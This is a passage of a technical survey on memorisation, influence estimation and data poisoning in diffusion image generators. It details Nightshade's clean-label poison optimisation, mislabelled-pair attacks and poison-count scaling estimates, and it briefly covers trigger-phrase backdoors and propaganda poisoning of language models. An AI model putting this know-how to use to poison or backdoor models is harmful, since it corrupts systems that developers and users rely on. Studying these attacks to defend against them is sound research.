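Large models can nevertheless reproduce individual training pictures almost exactly. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on 160 million images. The researchers generated 500 pictures from each of the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images, 175 million in all. Because different starting noise normally gives different pictures, they suspected a memorised image if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical to each other, and then compared the pictures with the training set. A strict pixel measure confirmed 94 copies, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109, or about one in 3,200 of the targeted images.

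The copied pictures typically had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. A hundred copies is less than one in a million of the training images. Because the search began with heavily duplicated images, it could not measure how often a model copies pictures that occur only once. To test this, the researchers tried to recover outliers, meaning images unlike anything else in the set. They tried 10,000 on Stable Diffusion and recovered none. Google's Imagen, a larger model that had trained for longer on a smaller set, reproduced 3 of 500 outliers, each of which occurred only once in its training set. It also reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images.

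In a further experiment, the researchers trained 16 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated about a million pictures. These included copies of 1,280 training images, 2.5% of the collection. A few copies among a million pictures barely affect an average, so a model can be stable in most of what it generates and still store some of its training images.

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that copies are harder to find in models without prompts, because there is no way to steer them towards a memorised picture, as a caption can in text-to-image models. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) examined groups of at least 250 near-identical images in Stable Diffusion's training data. Version 1.4 copied images from some of these groups, but only where the captions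 within the group were also alike.

To separate the two causes, Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small collections in which some images appeared more often than others. More repetition increased copying when an image always had the same caption, but reduced it when each repetition could have any of 20 machine-written captions. In another comparison, copying was lowest when every image had the same caption ("An image") and highest when images had specific descriptions. Random strings of words produced less copying than the descriptions, even though each image had a unique string. Somepalli and colleagues compare specific captions to keys that retrieve particular pictures from the model.

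This comparison also shows how copying differs from poisoning. When a picture has a unique caption, few other images affect what the model learns for that caption, so a hundred repetitions may be enough for the model to store the picture, even among 160 million images. When a planted picture is captioned "dog", the model also learns from all the real pictures of dogs. The extraction results show that a model can learn from a hundred consistent examples in a vast training set, but they don't show that a hundred examples can displace what the model has learned for a common word.

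Removing duplicates from the training data reduces copying but does not eliminate it. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 removed many duplicates before training, and the model copied almost nothing from the groups that Somepalli and colleagues had identified. But when they gave it 100,000 prompts from real users, about 1.2% of the pictures were similar enough to a training image to be likely copies. Some of these were false matches between very plain pictures, while other copies probably went unnoticed because the search covered only about 40% of the training data. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) had earlier given Stable Diffusion the captions of 9,000 training images. None of the results matched the image its caption came from, but some closely resembled other training images, often because of a key phrase in the caption, so a phrase can produce a close resemblance to a training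 image even when the rest of the prompt describes something else.

### When copying begins during training

A model's dependence on individual training images is affected by the number of images and also grows as training continues. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale CelebA faces and checked for copies during training. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

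The networks needed about 100,000 update steps to generate good faces, regardless of the size of the set. Copying began later, at a time proportional to the number of images $n$:

$$\tau_{\text{gen}}\approx 100{,}000,\qquad \tau_{\text{mem}}\approx 300\,n$$

For 10,000 images, this puts the start of copying at about 3 million steps, long after the pictures have become good. The two times meet at about 330 images. With fewer than that, a network of this kind starts to copy before it has learned to generate good new faces. (Fine-tuning on a handful of pictures is far below this number, although it starts from a model that can already draw.)

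Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delay copying, and not just because each image comes up less often. They used the whole set at every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had processed each of its images equally often, and larger sets still delayed copying. They attribute the delay to networks learning smooth functions first. The patterns that faces share produce a fairly smooth denoising function, but reproducing every training image exactly requires a separate sharp feature around each one. The more of these features there are, the longer they take to learn.

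Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality in much larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, in models that generate text, and in Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on part of its original data. However, the constant varies too widely for the formula to predict when a commercial model will start to copy. The network that Favero and colleagues trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images had begun to copy by the end of training, after only 16 steps per image, compared with about 300 in the experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues.

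Favero and colleagues also repeated the two-network experiment with only 2,048 faces in each set and followed both networks through training. At first the two generated nearly identical pictures. Once each network began copying its own training images, their pictures grew less alike. Small sets can therefore also produce stable models if training stops early enough.

However, stopping training early is unlikely to prevent poisoning. Planted pairs that all link the word "dog" to pictures of cats form a simple, repeated pattern, and networks seem to learn such patterns early. The attack also doesn't require the model to reproduce any of the planted pictures.

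### Estimating the influence of one image

The direct way to measure the influence of one training image is to train the model again without it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, write this leave-one-out effect as

$$\Delta_j=m(\theta_{\setminus j})-m(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights after training on everything, $\theta_{\setminus j}$ for the weights after training without image $j$, and $m$ for a measure of the output, such as the model's loss on a particular generated picture. Retraining without each image in turn is infeasible, because at the eight days per model that Shan and colleagues needed, testing each of their million pairs would take about 22,000 years. Training is also random, because the initial weights and the order of the images vary, and this randomness can easily hide the effect of a single image.

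Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Instead of removing an image, they reduce its weight in the loss by a tiny amount, calculate how the best weights $\theta$ would shift, and extend that shift in a straight line to full removal. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive the formula for diffusion models:

$$\Delta_j\approx\frac1N\;\nabla_\theta m^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(x_j)$$

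$N$ is the number of training images and $\ell(x_j)$ is the loss on image $j$. The gradient of this loss determines the direction in which training on the image moves the weights. The Hessian, $H$, contains the second derivatives of the average loss over the whole training set. In directions where the average loss curves more steeply, a single image shifts the weights less. The gradient of $m$ then converts the shift in the weights into a change in the output.

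A toy case shows what $H$ does. Suppose that one weight $\theta$ matters only for pictures of dogs, that there are $n_d$ of these among $N$ images, and that dog picture $j$ contributes a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-x_j)^2$, where $x_j$ is some feature of the dog, such as the length of its ears. The best $\theta$ is the average ear length. The Hessian is $n_d/N$, the gradient for picture $j$ is $\theta-x_j$, and the formula gives

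$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac1N\cdot\frac{N}{n_d}\,(\theta-x_j)=\frac{\theta-x_j}{n_d}$$

The size of the whole training set cancels out. The influence of one dog picture depends on how many other pictures affect the same weight, so adding a million photographs of teapots would not reduce it. Real networks share weights between subjects, so the cancellation is never exact, but it explains why the scarcity of a concept can matter more to a poisoner than the size of the dataset.

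The formula is hard to apply to real neural networks. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that it assumes a strictly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. The paper also notes that the formula's results in deep learning can change with training settings. The Hessian is also enormous. For a CIFAR-10 model with 35.7 million weights, quite small by current standards, it has more than a quadrillion entries. Mlodozeniec and colleagues approximate it layer by layer.

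Methods based on TRAK, which *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) adapted to diffusion models, compress the gradients instead. They multiply each one by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector $\phi$, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. The score of image $j$ for a generated picture $x$ is then

$$\tau_j=\phi(x)^{\top}\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi(x_j)\;r_j$$

The rows of $\Phi$ are the compressed gradients of all the training images, so $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ takes the place of the Hessian. The term $r_j$ reflects the model's remaining error on image $j$. D-TRAK, from *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023), replaces the training loss in this calculation with the squared size of the network's output. This improves the predictions, though Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that the change has no theoretical motivation. DAS, from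 *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), uses changes in the predicted noise itself.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

A common test is the linear datamodelling score. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, often halves. For each subset, they add up its images' scores to predict the model's loss on a generated picture. They then calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses across subsets. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 0%.

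On pictures generated by a CIFAR-10 model, *Diffusion Attribution Score* reports scores of 10% for TRAK, 16% for D-TRAK and 24% for DAS. On pictures from a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 12,500 paintings, the scores were 20%, 24% and 33%. These predictions are weak, perhaps because models trained on different random halves of a large set differ so little that there is little to predict. Another reason is that changes in the loss are a poor measure of changes in the picture. When the DAS researchers removed 1,000 random images from a set of 5,000 and regenerated 60 pictures, the correlation between the two was only 0.26. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found a more systematic error, which is that influence functions often predicted that removing a group of images would lower the loss on a generated picture, when removal mostly raised it.

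The estimates do better at finding the images that matter most. Serrà and colleagues generated 20 pictures with a model, identified the 2% of training images with the highest scores for each picture, and removed all of these training images together, up to 40% of the data. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining images and generated the 20 pictures again from the same seeds. For comparison, they repeated the process but removed randomly chosen images instead. Liu, Serrà and colleagues repeated this test with more methods in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026). The table gives their results as the AUC, which here is the probability that a picture changes more after targeted removal than another picture does after random removal. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

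| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MS-COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity (CLIP) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| D-TRAK | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DAS | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| MUCS (Serrà and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TID (Liu and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

MUCS makes the model unlearn the generated picture, then checks which training images the model handles worse as a result. TID uses gradients to estimate how removing a training image would change the way the model denoises the generated picture. Both methods clearly find images that matter, at least in the two collections without captions. With captions, their lead is small, and choosing the training images that look most like the generated picture works nearly as well as D-TRAK.

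For CIFAR-10, 2% is 1,000 training images per generated picture. Researchers remove hundreds or thousands of images to change a picture, even when they pick the most influential ones they can find. This fits with the finding that most single images have very little influence.

A training image can also influence one aspect of a generated picture without influencing another. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model generates a watercolour of a dog, and one training image may supply the dog while another supplies the watercolour style. A single influence score for the whole picture combines the two, although a poisoner is usually interested in only one.

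### Random and coordinated changes

The stability experiments and the extraction results are compatible, because small effects cancel when they are random and add up when they are coordinated. Let $I_j/N$ be the effect of training image $j$ on some measure of the output, for instance how strongly the model associates "dog" with dogs, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of $I_j$ across ordinary images. Suppose that a developer swaps $k$ images for random others from the same source. Some swaps push the measure up and others push it down, which leaves a typical change of $s\sqrt{2k}/N$. An attacker instead swaps in $k$ images that each push in the same direction, by an amount $a$. The change is then $ka/N$, which is larger by a factor of

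$$\frac{ka}{s\sqrt{2k}}=\frac as\sqrt{\frac k2}$$

If each planted image has the same influence as an ordinary one ($a=s$), 100 planted images have about 7 times the effect of 100 random swaps, and 10,000 have about 71 times the effect of 10,000 random swaps. An attacker can also choose images for which $a$ is much larger than $s$. The calculation assumes that the effects of individual images add up, which is only roughly true. *GUDA* (2026) found that estimating the effect of removing a whole group directly was more accurate than adding up the scores of its members.

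Accidental duplicates have a coordinated effect on training, because copies of one picture with one caption change the weights in almost the same direction every time, and these changes add up. If the captions vary, the copies change the associations of many different words, which helps explain why varying the captions reduced copying in experiments by Somepalli and colleagues. An adversary can instead pair many different pictures of cats with one word, so that the model learns to associate the word with cats rather than learning any single image.

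Randomly removing training images leaves the remaining images matched to their captions. If a developer removed 40% of a training set at random, a model would have fewer pictures of dogs to learn from, but captions that mention dogs would still be paired with pictures of dogs. By contrast, the attack by Shan and colleagues used 500 mislabelled pairs, which made up only 0.05% of the whole set but about 18% of the pairs for the targeted concept.

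## Why a few hundred mislabelled images can change what a common word produces

The 500 planted pairs made up such a large share of the examples for one concept because even a common word appears in very few captions. Shan and colleagues call this concept sparsity. They measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of about 600 million image-caption pairs that developers have often used to train image generators.

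### How often common words appear in captions

Shan and colleagues treated each of the 22,833 valid English words in the captions as a possible concept and counted the image-caption pairs that mention it. Over 92% of these concepts appear in less than 0.04% of the pairs, or fewer than 240,000. "Dog" is well above that threshold, appearing in about 0.1% of the pairs, or 600,000.

The 92% figure is a poor guide to common words, because the list of 22,833 words includes thousands that people rarely type into an image generator. Words that are popular in prompts appear in more captions than most words do, but they are still scarce. Ten of the words people use most in Midjourney prompts each appear in 0.07% of the captions on average, and four of the ten appear in more than 0.04%.

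These figures are word frequencies, the share of captions that contain the word itself. A picture of a labrador captioned "my puppy at the beach" doesn't count towards "dog", although a model can learn something about dogs from it. Shan and colleagues therefore also calculated a semantic frequency, which adds the pairs for all related concepts, identified by the threshold on CLIP text vector distance described earlier. The last column of the table gives this frequency as a number of pairs.

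| Word | Word frequency | Semantic frequency | Related pairs among 600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% | 19.7 million |
| night | 0.22% | 1.69% | 10.1 million |
| neon | 0.024% | 0.93% | 5.6 million |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% | 624,000 |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% | 282,000 |
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 72,000 |

For "fantasy" the two counts are almost the same, but for "neon" the count that includes related words is 39 times the count for the word itself. An attacker who targets "neon" faces 5.6 million clean pairs if training on related words protects a concept, but 144,000 if only captions with the word itself protect it. The effective number is probably somewhere in between, since the denoiser shares weights between related words but also learns to tell them apart.

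### The mislabelling experiments

Shan and colleagues tested whether mislabelled pairs could overcome the clean pairs for a single concept. They attacked 121 concepts: 91 everyday objects, such as "dog" and "boat", and 30 art styles, such as "cubism" and "anime". Each mislabelled pair combined a caption that mentioned the targeted concept with an image of an unrelated destination concept.

The experiments used four models. One was a latent diffusion model trained from scratch on 1 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with cleaned-up captions. Each targeted concept had an average of 2,260 clean pairs in this set, counted by semantic frequency. The other three models, Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd, had already been trained on hundreds of millions of pairs, and the planted pairs were included in a later update.

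With 500 planted pairs, the model trained from scratch failed to show the prompted concept in 77% of images according to the CLIP classifier, and in 82% according to people. With 1,000 pairs, these rates rose to 92% and 98%. The three existing models were somewhat harder to change. The attack succeeded 85% of the time by either measure with 750 pairs planted in the update, and more than 90% of the time with 1,000.

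The attack therefore works on common words with a number of images that one person could collect in a few days. But the model trained from scratch used a clean dataset about 600 times smaller than LAION-Aesthetic, and the other three models received the poison only in a small update. Neither setup included a full training run with a few hundred planted pairs and hundreds of thousands of clean pairs for the same word.

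### A case where the planted share predicts the result

Even at this small scale, the measured 77% is far above the 18% calculated earlier for an ideal learner, or 25% when the classifier's own mistakes are included.

The ideal-learner calculation is not always so far off. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on two small collections of photographs, one with 10 classes and one with 15. They chose one class as the target, for example garbage trucks. They then took a share $p$ of the images from all the other classes, added a small visible mark, and changed the captions to "A photo of a garbage truck". The planted share of all images with that caption is

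$$p_t=\frac{p\,N_{nt}}{p\,N_{nt}+N_t}$$

where $N_t$ is the number of real garbage trucks and $N_{nt}$ the number of images in the other classes. Pan and colleagues then generated 1,000 images with the target caption as the prompt and sorted them with a separately trained classifier. The planted shares below follow from the formula, on the assumption that all classes in a collection are the same size.

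| Collection | Images relabelled ($p$) | Planted share ($p_t$) | Generated images with the mark and the wrong subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette (10 classes) | 5% | 31% | 34% |
| ImageNette (10 classes) | 10% | 47% | 54% |
| Caltech15 (15 classes) | 5% | 41% | 53% |
| Caltech15 (15 classes) | 10% | 58% | 70% |

The failure rates are 3 to 12 percentage points above the planted share, compared with a gap of more than 50 points in the experiment by Shan and colleagues. Something about that larger experiment must have given each planted pair more influence on the model, or each clean pair less.

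One suspect is guidance, which exaggerates the caption's effect. With a guidance scale of $s$, a model draws pictures roughly in proportion to

$$p(x\mid y)\;p(y\mid x)^{\,s-1}$$

The first factor is how common picture $x$ is among training images with caption $y$. The second is how likely a picture like $x$ is to have that caption. Suppose the destination concept is "cat" and cats also have 2,260 clean pairs. Only 18% of the cat pictures then have captions that mention dogs, while nearly all the dog pictures do. At $s=5$, the scale Pan and colleagues used, an ideal learner would draw fewer than one cat per thousand images for the prompt "dog". Guidance should therefore reduce the effect of the mislabelled images, which makes the measured 77% even harder to explain.

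The same formula may explain why guidance did not stop the planted images from affecting pictures of garbage trucks. Every picture with the mark also had the target caption, so the second factor was close to 1 for planted and real pictures alike. Pan and colleagues did find that stronger guidance produced more pictures with the mark, but guidance strength mattered less than the number of planted images.

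### Four possible reasons for the gap

**How many clean pairs compete.** The planted share is much higher if the planted pairs compete only with captions that contain the word itself, and not with those for related words. Among the ten Midjourney words, semantic frequency is between 1.2 and 39 times word frequency, with a median ratio of about 7. Dividing 2,260 by 7 leaves about 320 clean pairs, so the 500 planted ones make up 61% of the total. A ratio of 13 would be enough to explain the measured rate by itself. This is only an inference, because the 121 targeted concepts may have different ratios, and related pairs surely offer some protection. It fits the results of Pan and colleagues, whose captions all named their class in the same words, so there was no doubt about which pairs to count.

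Shan and colleagues designed their attack around the argument that consistent planted pairs reinforce each other, while clean ones partly cancel out. But they did not measure the changes to the model's weights, and an attacker without access to the training run cannot measure them.

An experiment with inconsistent errors provides indirect evidence. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, also trained latent diffusion models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, this time using all of its roughly 3 million image-caption pairs. They swapped captions between randomly chosen pairs, so that between 2.5% and 20% of the captions belonged to another image. They then generated 50,000 images from captions in a different collection, MS-COCO, and compared them with real photographs.

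Swapping up to 7.5% of the captions, more than 200,000 pairs, improved the models. FID fell, the CLIP similarity between prompt and image rose, and the images became more varied. With more swaps, almost all the measures got worse, though some stayed better than those of the model trained on clean captions. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the errors, which they say kept the models from fitting their training examples too closely.

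At the highest rate, about 20% of the captions that mention dogs would have been paired with pictures of something else, slightly more than the 18% in the poisoning experiment, but the result was nowhere near a 77% failure rate. Random swaps link "dog" to many different things, such as a teapot, a bridge and a wedding, so much of their effect cancels out. Guidance also suppresses such pictures, because very few pictures of teapots have captions about dogs.

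The comparison supports the argument about consistency but doesn't settle it, because Chen and colleagues measured average quality over many prompts, while Shan and colleagues counted failures for one concept at a time. A few words can fail without changing the average much. Consistency could also explain why the garbage trucks followed the planted share so closely. In that experiment, the clean pairs all had the same short caption too, so the planted pairs' captions gave them no advantage, and the planted images came from nine or fourteen different classes. A direct test would keep the number of planted pairs fixed and vary only how many different things they show. Pan and colleagues came closest to this when they placed their marks on duplicated images instead of random ones, which raised the share of wrong subjects by 0.5 to 4 percentage points.

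The ideal-learner calculation predicts how many pictures will show a cat, but the attack success rate also counts as successes pictures that show neither a cat nor a recognisable dog. If poisoning leaves the model partway between two meanings, it may draw a distorted animal or an empty sofa, and CLIP may label the picture as another of its 91 objects.

For this to close the gap, most of the remaining dogs would have to be unrecognisable. If 18% of the images show cats, reaching 77% requires the classifier to reject 72% of the others:

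$$0.18+0.82\times 0.72\approx 0.77$$

A clean model's images fail this test less than 8% of the time, so the broad measure can matter only if the poisoning damages some images without turning them into cats. Shan and colleagues' success rate doesn't separate these two outcomes. Counting how many failed images show the destination concept would be an easy way to tell whether the attacker controls what the word produces or has only stopped it from producing the right images.

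Training on new pairs may partly overwrite what a model learned earlier. This may well explain why 750 planted pairs were enough to alter models that had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 pairs. It can't explain the result for the model trained from scratch, because its planted and clean pairs were part of the same run.

A rough calculation, which is an inference and not something Shan and colleagues measured, shows how well this fits. The 750 planted pairs outnumber the 100 or so clean ones for "dog" in an update of 100,000 pairs by more than seven to one:

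$$\frac{750}{750+100}\approx 0.88$$

If we count related words too, an average concept has 986,000 pairs among 600 million. The update would then contain about 164 pairs for that concept, and the planted share would be 82%. The measured success rate, 85%, is between this figure and the 88% calculated without related words. Both calculations assume an update of 100,000 pairs, the number in the paper's main text. The appendix gives 50,000, which would raise the 88% to 94%. If the original training data still counted in full, the planted share would be below 0.1%.

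So the models behaved almost as if they had learned only from the update. But the same calculation gives 75% to 83% for 500 planted pairs, and in the sample pictures from SDXL the attack was obvious with 1,000 planted pairs but not with 500. The effect seems to depend more on passing a threshold than on the exact share of planted pairs. The newest data also doesn't always override earlier training. In a separate test with optimised poison, whose images look correctly labelled, Shan and colleagues trained a poisoned model further on 200,000 clean pairs, and the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Those pairs would have included roughly 200 about dogs and no poison. Perhaps planted pairs change the model more than clean ones do, which would again suggest that consistency matters. But nobody seems to have tested recency separately by moving the same planted pairs to an earlier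 or later point in one training run.

Longer training is a less likely explanation. Pan and colleagues report that training their models for more steps did not strengthen the poisoning.

### How many images a larger training set would require

Concept sparsity makes the attack possible in a set of a million pairs, but a set of 600 million has 600 times as many pictures of dogs. Whether the attack remains practical depends on how fast the required number of planted images grows with the size of the set.

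Shan and colleagues measured this by adding clean pairs from LAION to the training data of the model trained from scratch. The number of optimised poison images needed for a success rate above 90% grew linearly with the number of clean pairs related to the concept, and averaged 2% of that number. Mislabelled pairs are much weaker. On the same model, 1,000 of them, equal to 44% of the number of clean pairs, gave a success rate of 92%.

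Applying the 2% relation to the whole of LAION-Aesthetic gives an estimate for a large model. "Dragon" has a semantic frequency of 0.104%, so

$$600{,}000{,}000\times 0.00104\times 0.02\approx 12{,}500$$

An attacker would need about 12,500 optimised images to change what "dragon" produces. This is also an inference, extrapolated linearly from a few thousand clean pairs per concept to 624,000. By the same method, "alien" would take about 1,400 images and "portrait" about 390,000, so the choice of word can matter more than the size of the training set. Counting only captions that contain the word "dragon" would lower its estimate to about 5,900. Using ordinary mislabelled pairs instead of optimised images, at 44% of the number of clean pairs, would raise it from 12,500 to about 275,000.

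Even the highest of these figures for "dragon" is less than 0.05% of the training set, far below the 5% to 20% suggested by older research on classifiers. But 12,500 is 25 times the 500 images in the original experiment. If the relation holds, a few hundred images are unlikely to change what a common word produces in a large model trained from scratch.

The 2% estimate does not apply to updates of a trained model. It would require almost 20,000 mislabelled pairs out of 986,000, yet attacks using 750 of the weaker pairs succeeded 85% of the time in continued training. A developer who regularly updates a model on small batches of new web images may therefore face a much greater risk than one who mixes the same images into a full training run.

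There is some theoretical reason to expect that a larger training set can tolerate proportionally more poisoned examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) concerns classifiers and proposes that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify a case correctly, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of size $N$. Cases that are easier to learn would therefore tolerate more poison. This limit applies to the best possible defence, however, and ordinary training could fail with far fewer poisoned examples.

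Experiments on language models seem at first to contradict the straight line. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. 250 planted documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

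Those documents taught the models what to do after a trigger phrase. Clean text contained almost no competing examples of what should follow that phrase, so adding more of it didn't weaken the effect. For a common word like "dog", however, every increase in the training data adds more images of real dogs, which compete with the mislabelled ones. The finding that the number of documents needed stays nearly constant should therefore apply more readily to rare or invented words in an image generator than to common ones.

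An attack without a trigger on language models is a closer match. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models trained on text with planted online discussions that favoured one of two competing names, such as one brand over another. A small model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured name 55.3% of the time without poison. This rose to 58.3% when planted discussions made up 0.001% of the training text, and to 73.9% when they made up 0.1%. A hundred times as much poison therefore shifted the preference only about six times as far. At a given share, the shift was roughly the same in models up to 1.3 billion parameters. Later training on example conversations removed more than half of the effect in the smallest model and over 85% in the largest.

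The closest full-scale test for images used a CLIP-type classifier. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports that replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of its 400 million image-caption pairs, made the model misclassify one chosen image 60% of the time. The simulated attackers could not control the captions.

Changing the label of one chosen picture is much easier than changing what a word means, because few training images affect that one picture, while hundreds of thousands affect "dog". The experiment shows that 1,000 planted images can still have an effect in a training set of 400 million pairs when they all serve one narrow purpose. No comparable test seems to exist for a common word in an image generator trained from scratch on hundreds of millions of pairs, and few groups outside the large developers could afford the full training run it would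 require.

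## Nightshade: poison images that look correctly labelled

Nightshade, Shan and colleagues' method for making clean-label poison, needs far fewer planted images than mislabelling does. The "optimised poison images" in the previous section were made with Nightshade.

### Why a faint change to the pixels can matter

Clean-label poison works because the denoiser trains only on latents. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, showed how little a picture's latent may have in common with its appearance. They chose a base image $x_b$ for viewers to see and a second image $x_c$ whose content they wanted to hide. A program then searched for a disguise $x_d$ that minimises

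$$\alpha\,D_1(x_b,x_d)+D_2\big(\mathcal E(x_c),\,\mathcal E(x_d)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal E$ is the image encoder. $D_1$ measures how different the disguise looks from the base image, and $D_2$ measures how far the disguise's latent is from the hidden image's latent. $\alpha$ sets how much the visible difference counts.

In one test, Lu and colleagues hid the letter "A" in four photographs of a water bottle and used only these altered photographs for textual inversion. This method learns a vector for a new word from a few pictures without changing the model's weights. Prompts with the new word produced the letter. They did the same with van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, hidden in three unrelated pictures.

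Lu and colleagues trace both their method and Nightshade to a 2018 attack on image classifiers. That attack altered a picture until a network computed nearly the same features for it as for a different picture. The network has to stay fixed, because further training could undo the match. This limits the attack's use against classifiers, but developers of latent diffusion models normally keep the encoder fixed.

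A faint change can have a large effect because the attacker can coordinate it across many pixels. Suppose that one number in the latent is a weighted sum of $n$ colour values, and that all the weights have size $w$ but some are positive and some negative. Random noise of strength $\varepsilon$ raises some terms and lowers others. An attacker can choose the direction of each change so that every term pushes the sum the same way:

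$$\Delta_{\text{random}}\approx\varepsilon\,w\sqrt n,\qquad \Delta_{\text{chosen}}=\varepsilon\,w\,n$$

For a patch of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, $n$ is 12,288, so the chosen change moves this number about 111 times as far as random noise of the same strength. Real encoders are not linear, and the attacker has to move thousands of latent numbers at once, so the actual advantage is probably smaller. But the calculation shows why a change too faint to notice can still alter the latent far more than camera noise would.

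### How Nightshade builds a poison image

The attacker starts with real photographs of the targeted concept, such as "dog", and chooses those whose captions focus on it, because a focused caption directs more of each training update to that concept. Nightshade measures focus by the cosine similarity between the text vectors of the caption and the concept. "A photo of a dog" should score higher than "our dog at Anna's wedding in the snow".

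The attacker then needs prototype images of the destination concept, which Shan and colleagues call anchor images. In an example from *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025), a doctoral dissertation by Nightshade's lead author, the destination concept is "cat" and an unpoisoned copy of SDXL generates the prototypes from the prompt "a photo of cat". Pictures from one short prompt are more alike than real photographs, and they show what the model already draws as a typical cat.

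Finally, a program alters each dog photograph $x$ to bring its latent closer to that of a prototype $x_a$. It searches for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\big\lVert \mathcal E(x+\delta)-\mathcal E(x_a)\big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\max\!\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta)-p,\;0\big)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the latent of the altered photograph and the latent of the prototype. The second term limits how visible the change is. It is zero while the LPIPS distance between the original and altered photographs stays below the limit $p$, here 0.07, and grows above it. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

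The search resembles training a network, except that the encoder's weights stay fixed and the pixels change. At each step, the program calculates how every pixel affects the total and adjusts each one slightly to reduce it. The attacker then publishes the altered photograph with its original caption, which still correctly describes what people see.

The limit on visible changes probably stops the search before the two latents match, so the finished image's latent likely lies somewhere between a dog's and a cat's. That could still be enough to change what the model generates for "dog", because every poison image's latent differs from an ordinary dog's in roughly the same direction.

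### How many images the attack needed

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on the same four models as the mislabelled pairs. The attack succeeded 70–80% of the time with 50 planted images and more than 84% with 200.

| Type of poison | Planted images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled, model trained from scratch | 500 | 77% |
| Mislabelled, continued training | 750 | 85% |
| Nightshade | 50 | 70–80% |
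| Nightshade | 200 | over 84% |

Nightshade therefore needed between about a tenth and a quarter as many images for a similar result. The difference must come mainly from its focused captions and uniform prototypes, because a Nightshade image only approaches the latent of a cat, while a mislabelled photograph of a cat has exactly that latent.

A comparison with Glaze also shows that shifting the latent is not enough to make an attack efficient. Glaze is an earlier tool from the same research group that alters artworks so that models trained on them learn the wrong style. When Shan and colleagues used a Glaze-type perturbation to poison a concept, they needed about 800 images.

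The share of planted images alone does not explain Nightshade's success either. An update of 100,000 pairs contains about 100 that mention dogs, so 50 planted images would make up a third of the dog pairs, and 200 would make up two thirds. The model trained from scratch had 2,260 clean pairs per concept, so the shares there would be about 2% and 8%. In both settings, the attack succeeded more often than these shares would suggest, so each planted image seems to have had more influence than a clean one. This fits the argument about consistency, although the success rates do not show which part of the method contributed most.

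### Transfer between models and persistence

An attacker usually doesn't know which model will train on the planted images. Shan and colleagues therefore optimised images with one model and used them to poison another. Success rates ranged from 72% to 96%, depending on the models.

Similar encoders are a likely reason that poison made for one model also works on another. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes SDXL's encoder as largely similar in structure to that of earlier Stable Diffusion models, though its developers trained it on different data. A change designed for one could well work on the other. But DeepFloyd, one of the four models, removes noise from pixels directly and has no latent encoder, so the altered pixels must affect its denoiser in some other way.

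Other altered images have transferred less well. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined perturbations meant to stop people from teaching a model a new subject. They worked about as well on Stable Diffusion 2.1 as on version 1.5, but perturbations made with version 1.5 had little effect on SDXL, and the paper gives no definite cause. Some perturbations of this kind are also designed to increase the denoiser's error, and may therefore depend more on the particular model than Nightshade's, which target only the encoder. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that Nightshade would transfer to every new design.

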